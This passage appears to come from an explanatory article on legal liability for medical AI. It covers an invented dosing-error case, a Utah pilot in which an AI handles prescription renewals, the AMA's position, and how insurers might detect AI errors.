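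In the invented case, the developer would probably respond that the hospital had supplied the wrong weight and that the software had calculated correctly. The patient would reply that people often confuse pounds with kilograms and that a safe dosing tool should anticipate this mistake. The directive makes it easier for her to get evidence for this argument, but it doesn't determine the outcome. It also leaves claims against the hospital and its staff to each country's own law.

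### Prescription renewals in Utah

Most of these rules assume that a clinician makes the decision. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic instead handles prescription renewals with less routine human review. Tanner reports that the company has obtained malpractice insurance and that the state was considering shared liability. Anderson sees the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some liability as their products become more autonomous.

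This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's position. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports a June resolution that AI tools should work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". The public seems to hold similar views. KFF cites polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a person did a final review.

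Still, renewals are a sensible place to try it. The patient has usually taken the drug before, a doctor chose it originally, and there is more margin for error than in intensive care. The most likely serious mistake is an omission, such as renewing a drug without noticing that the patient's failing kidneys have made it dangerous. A pharmacist may catch this when dispensing the drug, but only with access to recent test results. A hurried doctor approving dozens of renewals might miss it too.

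Utah's approach also avoids asking a doctor to sign for a decision she hasn't really made. If something goes wrong, the patient can claim from an insured company, and the insurer has a reason to ask how often the AI makes mistakes before setting the premium. But insurers learn about errors mainly through claims. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never suspect the prescription renewal, so neither she nor the insurer would learn of the error unless somebody compared the AI's decisions with what later happened to its patients.
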